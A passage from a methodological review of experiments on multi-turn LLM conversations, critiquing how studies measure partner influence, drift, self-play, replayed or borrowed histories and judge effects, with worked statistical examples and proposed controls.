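For example, the centres might be 10 apart, with every debate ending √50 ≈ 7.1 from its centre in a direction at right angles to all the others. The numerator is then 50 and the denominator is 100 + 50 + 50 = 200, so the pull is 0.25. Off-axis drift is 0.66. Contraction is zero, because the mixed endpoints are exactly as far apart as the self-play endpoints. A paper could therefore report that both models moved a quarter of the way towards each other when neither had moved.

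Contraction is therefore better evidence of influence than the pull. In Ko and Geiping's results, its 95% interval lies above zero in 13 of 17 rows. But contraction can also arise because two messages from one conversation share a subject, while messages from separate self-play debates may not. Two speakers who have spent ten turns discussing emergency phone calls will look similar even if neither has copied the other's manner.

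Noise also distorts dominance, because a model whose self-play endpoints vary more will seem more malleable. The size of the distortion depends on how much endpoints vary when the same debate is rerun. Ko and Geiping do not report this variation, but their spread across topics is a rough upper limit, since it combines noise with lasting differences between topics. The distances they report are enough to do the calculation for five of Gemini's partners. Positive numbers mean that the partner dominates Gemini.

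| Gemini's partner | Reported dominance over Gemini | If all the spread were noise, and neither model had any influence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.48 | −0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| Nemotron | −0.16 | −0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.33 | −0.50 |

Gemini has by far the smallest spread, so noise makes it look stronger than its partners. Haiku, Qwen and GPT-4o mini dominated it anyway, which makes those three results more convincing. Gemini's apparent dominance over Nemotron and Grok could be due entirely to noise.

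Another of Ko and Geiping's checks supports the same conclusion. When they averaged each model's endpoints over the 20 topics before computing the measures, dominance changed direction in 7 of 17 rows. They treat the averaged version as less reliable because it raises contraction to 44.0%. But averaging also removes most of the run-to-run noise, so some of the reversals may be corrections.

In the appendix, Ko and Geiping computed a noise baseline for off-axis drift by replacing the mixed endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint from another topic. The baseline was 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real debates, so ordinary spread accounts for most of the off-axis drift. They did not compute a similar baseline for the pull.

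The best baseline for the pull is a second self-play run on every topic. Put in place of the mixed endpoint, it shows how much pull appears when the partner has not changed. It also allows an estimate without the bias, in which the first run (s_A1, s_B1) marks the starting point and the second (s_A2, s_B2) gives the direction:

corrected pull = (m_A − s_A1) · (s_B2 − s_A2) / [(s_B1 − s_A1) · (s_B2 − s_A2)]

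The numerator and denominator should each be averaged over the topics before dividing. Because no deviation appears twice now, the numerator averages zero when B has no influence. For seven models and 20 topics, this requires 140 more debates.

Both the self-play and the mixed debates would need repeating. Grok and Qwen appear twice in the published results, with Qwen dominant by 0.227 and 0.264, but if both rows use the same self-play endpoints, these similar figures share the same error. The published intervals don't account for shared error either. A self-play endpoint that is off by chance shifts a model's measured pull with every partner on that topic, and resampling the separate pairings treats those shifts as independent.

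### Self-play is also a loop

In self-play, a model's copy is still a partner that reacts to it, so even a noise-free endpoint would not show what the model does alone, although Ko and Geiping call the self-play regions "model-intrinsic". In the two-sided illustration, the biased model reached 1.0 with its copy and only 0.2 with a partner fixed at 0. When a model moves away from its self-play endpoint in a mixed debate, it may be following the new partner, or it may no longer have a copy reinforcing its habits.

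Comparing several new partners helps separate the effect of losing the copy from the effect of a particular partner, since every new partner removes the copy. In Ko and Geiping's scores for conversational traits, Claude Haiku scored about 0.34 in self-play for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen. Other models scored 0.15 higher on this trait, on average, with Haiku than in their own self-play. With the other partners, the average change was between about zero and 0.04, so losing the copy explains little of the increase with Haiku. In one debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had really tested their agreement, and Gemini began analysing the discussion in the same way.

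Flattery is harder to interpret. It rose by 0.08 to 0.12 with Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, and fell by 0.02 to 0.04 with Grok, Haiku and Nemotron. The second group may discourage flattery, or may just not return it as a copy of the same model would. Either way, the same models flatter more with the first group of partners than with the second.

### The full crossed design

The natural next step is to have every target meet every partner, including its own copy. Each score then splits into

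score = overall mean + target effect + partner effect + pairing effect + chance

Psychologists who study groups divide people's behaviour in the same way, into actor, partner and relationship effects. The table below gives invented flattery scores, from 0 to 100, for three models.

| Target | With A | With B | With C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 46 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 42 | 48 | 30 | 40 |
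| C | 32 | 26 | 32 | 30 |
| Mean | 46 | 40 | 34 | 40 |

The target effect is the row mean minus the overall mean, so it is +10 for A and −10 for C. The partner effect is the column mean minus the overall mean. Models flatter 6 points more than average when they talk to A, and 6 points less when they talk to C. Adding both effects to the overall mean gives a predicted score of 40 + 10 + 6 = 56 for A with its copy. The actual score is 64, and the extra 8 points are the pairing effect. For every model in the table, the pairing effect is +8 with its own copy and −4 with each of the others.

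The squared effects, summed over the nine cells, are 600 for targets, 216 for partners and 288 for pairings. Targets therefore account for 54% of the variation, partners for 20% and pairings for 26%.

A study that used only self-play would measure only the diagonal, where A scores 64 and C scores 32, and would report that A is 32 points more flattering than C. Across the same three partners, the difference is 20. The other 12 points arise because self-play changes the partner along with the target, and A is also the partner that draws out the most flattery.

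Ko and Geiping came close to this design, testing 16 of the 21 possible mixed pairs. The missing pairs matter most for GPT-4.1 nano, whose high pull was measured with only one partner, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini dominated it by 0.364, but also dominated Nemotron by 0.251 and Gemini by 0.245, and the intervals overlap. GPT-4.1 nano may be unusually malleable, or it may look that way because its only partner came from the same developer, which makes the pair the closest in the study to a model talking with a copy of itself.

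Anyone running the full design should plan for a few complications:

- Each pairing needs several runs on the same topic. With one run per cell, a pairing effect looks the same as chance.
- If the two sides have different roles, or one always speaks first, each pair should also run with the roles and the speaking order swapped.
- Both sides' scores come from one transcript and are not independent, so error estimates should resample whole conversations.
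- The models should come from several developers, or the partner effects may describe one family's habits.

Seven models make 28 pairings, counting self-play. With 20 topics and three runs per topic, that is 1,680 debates before any swaps. When pairing effects are large, publishing the whole table is better than publishing only the row means, because a reader who wants to connect two particular models needs the result for that pair.

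The target effect is an average over the partners in the table, none of which are human, so it may not hold for conversations with people. It is also still measured in closed loops, so a target that draws out flattery and then returns it will score high with every partner.

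## Holding one side's turns fixed

A partner can react to the target no matter how many partners a study tries. An experimenter can prevent this by fixing the partner's messages before the target writes anything. If two targets receive the same messages and still behave differently, the difference cannot come from what each drew out of its partner. Researchers use several versions of this test, and each removes different effects.

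### Three kinds of open-loop test

The simplest way to hold one side's turns fixed is to use a script. The experimenter writes the partner's turns, or a program fills templates with the facts of the case, and every target receives the same turns in the same order. This removes the partner's reactions and any habits of a partner model, though the script has its own style.

Replay takes the partner's turns from a recorded conversation, while the target writes all its replies afresh. The recording may come from an earlier run of the target or from a conversation with another model. Replay removes the partner's reactions to the new replies, but the partner's turns still reflect how the recorded conversation affected it, including any drift.

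In the third kind, the target receives a borrowed transcript with both sides filled in, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and writes only the last reply. This also removes the effect of the target's own earlier behaviour.

The earlier illustration of the loop shows how much this choice matters. Suppose two biased copies have talked until both settled at 1.0, and the recorded turns come from that stage.

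| Test | Biased target | Unbiased target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, nothing fixed | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Script with the partner at 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Replay of the recorded partner turns | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Full recorded history, last reply only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In replay, the biased target reaches 1.0, the same as in self-play, even though the other side no longer reacts to it. An unbiased target reaches 0.8 on the same recording, so drift in replay doesn't prove that the target tends to drift. Replay can measure the difference between two targets given the same messages, which here is the direct effect of 0.2. With a full borrowed history, the difference shrinks to 0.1 because the target has only one turn in which its bias can have an effect.

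### What replay does to individual results

Chen and colleagues also tried a borrowed full history on the 200 TurnFlow cases. Each case spreads a user's requirements over several turns, and the target passes if its last reply satisfies them. The pass rate was 32.5% with the borrowed history, 35.0% with replay, 36.5% with the reactive user and 43.5% with scripted templates. Replay and the reactive user differ by only three cases, which might suggest that replay can substitute for the reactive user with less compute.

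A similar average pass rate does not show that replay measures the same thing as a live conversation, because individual verdicts can flip in opposite directions and cancel out. Chen and colleagues picked pairs of models in which one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it. When the failing model received the user turns recorded with the passing model, it passed in 45.8% of cases. When the passing model received the user turns recorded with the failing model, it failed in 54.2%. Replaying a model's own earlier user turns changed only 3.6% of verdicts. With full borrowed histories, these rates rose to 62.5% and 60.4%, and no verdicts changed when the history was the model's own.

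The simulated user's turns could depend on the model it talked to, called the target, because each turn responds to the target's last message. One model reads that message and lists what the target asked, settled or got wrong. Fixed rules then decide what the user does next, such as correcting a mistake or supplying a missing fact, and a model words the turn. In one scenario, the user wants a camera for at most $750. A target that asks about money may learn this limit before it recommends anything, while one that doesn't ask may learn it only after praising an $899 camera. A third model that receives either recording is helped or hindered by what the original target did or didn't ask, rather than by its own questions.

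### Does picking opposite verdicts inflate the flips?

Chen and colleagues interpret the flips as a sign that recorded turns depend on their source model, but selecting pairs with opposite verdicts can produce the same pattern by chance.

Suppose the two models are identical, but the simulated user's wording varies by chance between runs, making half of all conversations easy enough to pass every time and the other half too hard to pass at all. Any pair with opposite verdicts then consists of one easy conversation and one hard one. Exchanging the user turns flips every verdict in these pairs, and replaying each model's own turns flips none, even though the turns don't depend on which model elicited them. The 3.6% control can't rule this out, because it gives each model the same easy or hard turns again.

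A better control would be to rerun the selected scenarios with the reactive user. In this example, half the verdicts would flip, which is half the rate produced by exchanging turns. The two TurnFlow rates average 50%, so luck could explain the whole effect if about 25% of the selected verdicts flipped in fresh runs. If only 5% flipped, most of the effect would have to come from the source model. Chen and colleagues report no such runs. Another useful check would be to exchange user turns between two runs of the same model on the same scenario, one that passed and one that failed.

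They also don't report the number of pairs. Each pair can count once in each direction, and 48 is the smallest number that gives all four percentages (22, 26, 30 and 29 out of 48). With 48 pairs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap between 45.8% and 54.2% may be chance, but the gap between either figure and 3.6% almost certainly isn't.

So the user's turns clearly affect the verdict, but it is uncertain how much of that effect comes from the model that elicited them. Either way, comparing targets on a single recording per scenario is risky. A study could record the user with every target and replay each recording to every target. The results would form a table like the one for targets and partners, with recordings in place of partners. Unusually high scores for targets on their own recordings would reveal the advantage.

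The flips may be consistent with the simulator swap described earlier, in which no target moved by more than four points and all four kept their order, although the gap between second and third place shrank from four points to one. The rules that decide what the user does next stayed the same in every version of that swap. The comparison also covers only totals, and replay hardly changed the total either. Counting the individual verdicts that changed with the simulator would make the two results comparable.

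### Good histories, bad histories and the judge

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, tested how much the writing quality of a borrowed history affects models that play fictional characters. They took five real conversations of more than 20 rounds and kept every user message and plot event. They produced two new versions of the character's replies, one specific and natural, the other generic and repetitive. Four models each wrote a single reply at 20 points in every conversation, and a judge model scored these replies from 1 to 5. None of the scored replies were added to the history for the next point.

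| Model | After the good history | After the poor history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |

The average gap was 0.33. Sonnet and Gemini changed places, but Gemini led by only 0.01 after the poor history, so the ranking hardly changed. It matters more that the gap differed between models. DeepSeek came last both times, but it was 0.21 behind the next model after the good history and 0.48 behind after the poor one. A benchmark's author could therefore more than double DeepSeek's deficit by using worse conversations as the history.

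Zhu and colleagues also report that good histories raised scores by 0.21 and poor ones lowered them by 0.13. These two figures are less reliable because the four models never answered the original histories, and the baseline is instead the replies from the original conversations. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 above that baseline even after the poor history, presumably because it writes better replies and not because the poor history helped it.

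The judge reads the history along with the reply, so a score can change even if the reply does not. To separate the history's effect on the judge from its effect on the replies, Zhu and colleagues kept all the replies the same and swapped the histories shown to the judge.

| | Judge sees the good history | Judge sees the poor history |
|---|---|---|
| Reply written after the good history | 4.64 | 4.50 |
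| Reply written after the poor history | 3.85 | 4.30 |

The difference between the rows shows the effect of the changed replies. It is 0.79 in the first column and 0.20 in the second, or about 0.49 on average. The difference between the columns shows the effect on the judge. Seeing the good history raised the score of the first kind of reply by 0.14 and lowered that of the second by 0.45, an average change of −0.16. The two effects add up to the 0.33 gap. The models did write worse after a poor history, but the scores hid part of the decline because the judge also saw the history.

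Both rows fit the explanation that a reply suits the conversation it was written for. Replies averaged 4.47 with their own history and about 4.18 with the other one. That difference of nearly 0.3 points is almost as large as the gap the experiment was meant to measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that a weak reply looks worse next to a good history because the contrast is sharper. This fits the second row but not the first, where a strong reply scored slightly lower after a poor history, although contrast alone should have raised its score.

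Any study that scores replies from fixed-turn tests should run this swap on a sample. It could also have the judge score some replies with only the user's last message visible. This keeps earlier turns from affecting the score, but the judge would miss any contradictions with them.

To avoid borrowed histories, Zhu and colleagues train a simulated user on each of five real people and let it converse freely with every target. To check the simulators, they replayed real conversations held out of training, generated the person's next message and asked a judge which of two messages was human. The judge picked the simulator's message 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But this check is itself an open-loop test with a borrowed history. It tests one message at a time, so a simulator could pass it and still stop resembling the person after twenty messages of its own. All the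 training conversations were also with the same model, so the test can't show how these people would react to a different one.

### Replaying real people's messages

Using recorded human messages avoids the need for a simulated user. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used them in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* after their simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. In the main study, 111 people solved an endgame puzzle in the board game Othello with help from GPT-5.5, which had the best next move in its instructions. People who thought aloud more often did better on later puzzles without help, while those who asked directly for the move did worse.

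The researchers wanted to know whether the way people ask changes the help they get. They first had models play the participants, using varied personas and 14 examples of real messages. The examples raised the simulated messages' similarity in style to the human ones from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is identical, but the behaviour still differed. When real participants thought aloud, the odds that the assistant named the best move were 0.44 times as high as when they didn't, compared with 2.22 times as high for simulated participants.

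Part of this reversal may come from a difference in how the two figures were calculated. The human figure is adjusted for other things said in the same message, such as a request for the answer, while the simulated figure apparently is not. Simulated participants also combined several of these things in one message more often than humans did. In any case, Li and colleagues stopped relying on complete simulated conversations and returned to the real ones. They had a model rewrite a single human message and kept the earlier conversation, the board and the assistant the same.

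| Change to the human message | What the assistant's reply contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From asking about the next move to asking about the last one | A description of the board | 16% | 94% |
| From "is a7 good?" to "what should I play?" | The best move | 46% | 94% |
| The reverse | The best move | 94% | 74% |

The first two changes had effects in the same direction with all four assistant models tested, ranging from 42 to 82 points for the first and from 18 to 55 for the second.

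The last row shows that a fixed history still influences the assistant's replies. The rewritten messages in that row ask about a particular move, as the original messages in the second row do, but the assistant gave the best move 74% of the time, compared with 46% in the second row. Perhaps the people who originally asked for the answer had already received several answers, and the assistant kept giving them. Or the rewriting model, which had to invent a move to ask about, may have chosen moves that the assistant was more likely to endorse.

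This kind of replay measures only the assistant's next reply. The participant's next message responds to what the assistant originally said, so it may make no sense after the new reply. The experiment therefore shows that a message's form changes the help a person gets at that moment, but not whether the difference would grow over a conversation or improve the person's play.

### The same treatment in open and closed loops

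Game experiments make it easier to compare the two kinds of loop, because each turn ends in a choice between two actions. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran closed-loop experiments in which pairs of agents played ten rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half the games, each agent first sent the other a non-binding one-sentence message (cheap talk). Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

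For the open-loop test, Lorè and colleagues took recorded games with messages, kept the history up to each decision and changed only the latest message. They read the model's probability of choosing action A directly. If this is p in one round and q in the next, the chance that the two choices differ is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how far the preference moves between rounds, and the other two measure how undecided the model is within each round. If the preference goes from 0.9 to 0.1, the model has a 0.82 chance of switching, of which 0.64 comes from movement. If it stays at 0.5, the chance is 0.50, all of it from indecision.

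The seven versions of the latest message differ in text and apparent author. The table gives the reduction in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's text, shown as the partner's | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own text, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
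| Partner's text, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own text, shown as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated text with no speaker | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Qwen, the apparent author of a message affects switching more than the real author does. A message written by either agent reduces switching by about 13 points when it appears to come from the partner, and by less than 5 when it appears to be the agent's own. About a third of the 12.9-point reduction comes from a steadier preference and the rest from less indecision.

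The unrelated text was a string of plain facts, beginning "The sky is blue." Every model switched more when this text appeared to come from the partner. A bland script is therefore not necessarily a neutral baseline, because a message that ignores the conversation can disrupt the target's behaviour more than silence does.

Messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points in the closed loop, but the latest message made almost no difference in the open loop. The open-loop result doesn't rule out an effect of messages on Granite, because all the fixed histories came from games with messages, in which Granite already switched only about 18% of the time. Deleting the latest message leaves the earlier ones in place, along with the steady play they may have produced. Testing whether a message can break an established habit of switching would require inserting messages into recorded games without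 any, and the researchers did not run the seven versions on such games.

The effect of a message can reverse depending on the history. In another open-loop test, Lorè and colleagues varied the partner's last action and gave the partner either a cooperative or a selfish message. For Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had just chosen A and lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had chosen B. The average, a reduction of 6.2 points, describes neither case. A fixed-turn test with only one of these histories would have found one effect and missed the other.

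In their last experiment, Lorè and colleagues altered the target model's internal activations and ran the Prisoner's Dilemma games afresh. They identified an activation pattern that distinguishes cooperative from selfish messages, and removed it whenever the model chose an action. They paired each altered game with an unaltered one that used the same random seed. Removing the pattern at the most sensitive layer raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. Because every altered action also changed the later history, the 64-point rise is a total effect that includes the loop. They didn't remove a random pattern for comparison in these games, so it is uncertain whether the rise depended on this particular pattern.

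All four models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched after every round, a crude habit that accounts for much of the 63.8%. The results are therefore better evidence about the methods than about how larger models would play.

### Spotting mismatches and choosing a test

Eventually, a fixed message responds to something the target never wrote. The user may answer a question the target didn't ask, thank it for advice it didn't give, or object to a mistake it didn't make. The target may then apologise for the imaginary mistake or spend its reply sorting out the confusion, and a judge may count either response as drift.

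Scripts can also contradict themselves. Chen and colleagues gave a simulated user a preset task for each turn, such as revealing a fact, and let a model supply the wording. When they checked the conversations by hand, only 14 of 40 presented the scenario faithfully, compared with 35 of 40 for the reactive user. One user said that one children's camp was the only possible choice and then asked to book a different one. Another asked for a weekly schedule that should have exposed a clash with a 4:30 call, but had never mentioned leaving the office at 4:15. The target could not have found the clash without that fact, so its failure to find it is not evidence about its abilities.

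A reader who doesn't know which target is which can mark the first fixed message that no longer follows from the target's reply. Researchers can then compare the targets using only the turns before that point. They should also report when the mismatches begin for each target. A target that resembles the source model will usually fit the recording for longer, which gives it an advantage unrelated to the trait under study.

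| Claim | Suitable test | Typical sign of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A flatters more than B when the user behaves the same way | Several scripts, each given to both models | The user ignores a direct question or contradicts an earlier turn |
| A drifts more than B with realistic users who can't react | Replay of recordings made with A, B and other models | The user answers a question that this target never asked |
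| What a partner writes to A would make B drift more | Replay to B of partner turns recorded with A, compared with turns recorded with B in a separate run | The partner refers to something only A wrote |
| A and B would reply differently at this point in a conversation | Full borrowed history with only the last reply regenerated | The target corrects or disowns "its" earlier replies |
| The wording of a request changes the reply | Real human messages with one message rewritten | The rewritten message refers to a move or fact that doesn't fit the situation |
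| A and B will drift if somebody connects them | None of these, because the claim is about a closed loop | – |

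## Separating the partner's influence from a long or self-written history

Fixing the partner's messages stops the partner from reacting to the target, but the transcript still gets longer every turn, and much of it is the target's own writing. The transcript's length, the amount of text from the target and the amount from the partner all increase together, so a plot of drift against turn number can't show which of them affects drift. An experimenter has to edit the transcript to separate their effects.

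| What grows | Control |
|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | Neutral text of the same length, or the same number of turns in which nothing new happens |
| The target's own words | Keep the partner's messages and replace the target's earlier replies with neutral text |
| The partner's words | Keep the target's replies and replace the partner's messages, or let the target write alone |

Such edits measure how much each source contributes to the target's next reply. In the earlier illustration of the loop, once two biased copies have settled at 1.0, that reply consists of 0.5 from the target's own history, 0.4 from its partner and 0.1 from its bias. Blanking the target's own earlier replies lowers the next reply to 0.5, while blanking the partner's messages instead lowers it to 0.6.

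The figure of 0.6 overstates what the target does by itself. Its recorded replies are at 1.0 only because a biased partner helped push them there. If the target had written its whole history opposite a neutral partner, it would be at 0.2. The other 0.4, two thirds of the total, comes from the partner's earlier influence on the replies in the target's history.

### Loops with no partner

A model can fall into a repeating cycle without a conversation partner. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each prompt contained only the latest version, so it never grew longer. The versions soon began to alternate, each resembling the one from two rounds earlier.

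Wang and colleagues scored this as 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, where a distance of 0 means identical text. Llama3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. The score alone doesn't prove a cycle, because a model that repeated one sentence forever would score 1. The better evidence is that odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did even-numbered ones, while neighbouring versions differed more.

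Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that sees only B and has to change it will often arrive back at A. When the prompt also showed the previous version, and the new one had to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. The selection rule also contributed. The program normally kept the most probable of ten candidates, and the cycle weakened when it chose one at random instead.

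The two-step cycle persisted when the rounds alternated among four different models, because it came largely from the task. This complicates the rule that drift which persists with every partner probably comes from the target. Before attributing drift to the target, researchers should check that other targets behave differently when given the same task. The Olmo copies that sent the same paragraphs back and forth may have been in a similar cycle.

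In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran one small model for 50 rounds under each of two prompts, starting from the same sentence about music. When the prompt asked for a slightly more fluent version, the text settled, and its similarity in meaning to the original stayed near 0.75. When the prompt asked the model to summarise the text and negate its main idea, the similarity was mostly below 0.2 and the text never settled.

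Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls the outcome and the model does not. The first claim is well supported, but an experiment with one model can't show that the model makes no difference. The second prompt also requires a reversal every round, so a model that follows it has little chance to settle.

Neither prompt produced a cycle in this experiment. This is compatible with the paraphrasing results, because Tacheny compared meanings while Wang and colleagues compared wording. If a model alternates between two sentences that say the same thing in different words, comparing the wording shows a cycle, while comparing the meanings shows a resting point.

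In both experiments, each new text replaced the last, whereas a conversation keeps all the earlier messages. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) treats the rule for updating the text as a part of the loop separate from the model, and distinguishes appending, replacing and dialogue. A solo control for a conversation should therefore let the target's replies accumulate, with something like "Please continue" in place of the partner's messages.

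### Giving an instruction piece by piece

Much of the evidence on self-written history comes from tasks with a correct answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* split 600 instructions into pieces. In one maths problem, the simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once.

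Rewording explains little of this loss. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. But Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran the same check on systems that look up documents before replying. The average loss was 11.7%, and for some systems much of it appeared as soon as the question was reworded, before there was any conversation. A study of gradual instructions should therefore always include a test where the model receives all the pieces as a list.

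Length is a poor explanation too, since splitting an instruction into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini unreliable. Another test added a final message that repeated every piece.

| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then all repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the pieces recovered about half of the loss. Missing information is unlikely to explain the remaining 14 to 18 points, because the last message contained all of it. The prompts differed in what came before that message, including the model's own premature answers. On code and maths, the average score was 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, because the problems models answer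 early may differ from the ones they wait on.

### Replacing the target's own replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of earlier replies directly. They ran five models on 627 gradual instructions from the same benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell from one-shot to gradual instructions by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). Grok 4.5 had the best one-shot score but not the smallest drop.

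They then kept the user's messages from the recorded conversations and replaced every earlier reply from the target with the word "Acknowledged". The target wrote only a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.133 on code. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across all tasks, while the other four models improved. One possible reason for the losses is that useful work was removed from the history along with the mistakes. Another is that a model that sees a history full of "Acknowledged" may give the same reply again instead of writing the program the user needs. Counting the final replies that contain no attempt at an answer would show how often this happened.

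On tasks graded pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The raw counts are more informative than the rates because, if the original and new answers differed only by luck, about as many conversations would move from failure to success as from success to failure. Only the excess of 108 conversations, or 5.6% of the total, is evidence of a net gain.

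"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a normal reply, so the gain might have come from the shorter history. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until it matched the length of each original reply. On 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 with the repeated word. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, which rules out a large effect of length on these conversations, but length could still have an effect the size of the 0.027 average gain.

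The match is also rough because Li and colleagues counted stretches of text between spaces, while models process tokens, which are often parts of words. A long line of code without spaces counts as one stretch but may be dozens of tokens. When they checked Qwen3-14B's prompts, the token counts differed substantially. Replies were limited to 1,000 tokens, so most of these histories are short compared with fifty turns of open conversation.

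*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. In one, a user asked for code to plot data with one method, then asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from the old code into the new, where it didn't belong. A judge model found carry-over of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies from GPT-5.2.

Huang and colleagues took the three most common types, with 39, 30 and 27 cases, and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All three counts fell to zero. They conclude that the content of the replies matters more than their length. That is probably right for copied settings and invented facts, but the measure partly guarantees the result, because a model can't carry over an error that is no longer in its history. It would have been better to measure whether the new replies were correct. The replacement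 text wasn't neutral either, since in one case GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies and called them "unrelated garbage text".

### Why selected failures improve on any rerun

Huang and colleagues began with faulty replies, and many other studies begin with conversations that went wrong. This makes almost any remedy look effective, because some of the failures will be bad luck and can succeed on a rerun even if the remedy does nothing. The same problem applies to the τ-bench tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs.

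In practice, runs still differ at temperature 0, even though the model always picks its most probable next token and should in principle produce the same output each time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found a gap of about 50 points between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction, given gradually, and about 30 points remained at temperature 0. A single different token early on can change the rest of the conversation.

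Li and colleagues faced this problem in their second experiment, Turn Surgery. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than in one shot. They replaced one of the model's replies at a time with "Acknowledged" and kept the history before it. They then replayed the user's later messages and let the model write all its later replies again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the final score.

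Each conversation had about six replies to edit, and so about six chances to improve. Even if each rerun had only a 15% chance of success regardless of the edit, about 62% of conversations would improve at least once (1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62). The headline figure is therefore weak evidence that the edited replies caused the failures.

The remedy is to run an unedited replay, in which the program keeps the original reply and has the target rewrite everything after it, and to compare the result with the edited version. The target generates both continuations afresh, so chance no longer favours the edit. If edited replays succeed 28% of the time and unedited ones 20%, the edit adds 8 percentage points, not the 28 found by comparing it with the recorded failures, whose success rate is zero.

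Li and colleagues ran this control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, which gave 219 pairs of replays. The edited replays scored 0.085 higher on average, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.154. The edited replay scored higher in 57 pairs, the unedited replay scored higher in 35, and 127 were tied. The model's earlier replies contributed to its failures, although most single replies made no difference to the score. In the full set of 237, the average gain over the recorded scores was 0.148, but that set includes four other models, so comparing this gain with 0.085 doesn't show how much of it was luck.

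An unedited replay corrects for luck in the new replies, but not for selecting conversations that failed. On the same 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies gained 0.358 over an unedited rerun of the final answer, compared with 0.027 across all conversations. Failed conversations tend to have unusually harmful histories, so replacing those histories helps more than replacing an average one. To learn about the target in general, a study has to edit successful conversations as well.

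No simple rule identified the harmful replies. A reply's distance from the final request had almost no relation to the effect of removing it. In Qwen3-14B, edits that improved the score changed the model's later activations more than edits that left the score unchanged, but no single internal measure worked for every task.

### A long conversation in which nothing changes

Another way to control for length is to keep the conversation long but uneventful. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied users who add, revise and withdraw requirements before asking for a final answer. A model fails if it follows an outdated requirement, which they call "intent drift". Their control has the same number of turns and about as much user text, but the user states the final requirements at the start and then confirms, turn after turn, that nothing has changed.

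| Qwen3.5-122B's average score | Single prompt | Long, nothing changes | Requirements change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 tasks | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |
| 21 maths problems | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| The other 104 tasks | 0.743 | 0.747 | 0.429 |

Overall, the uneventful conversation accounts for a drop of 0.044 and the changes of mind for another 0.265, but neither figure is typical once the maths problems are separated out. In maths, the extra turns account for the whole drop, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model committing to an answer too early. The extra turns cause no drop on the other problems. A length control can therefore show a small effect on average and still fail completely for one kind of task.

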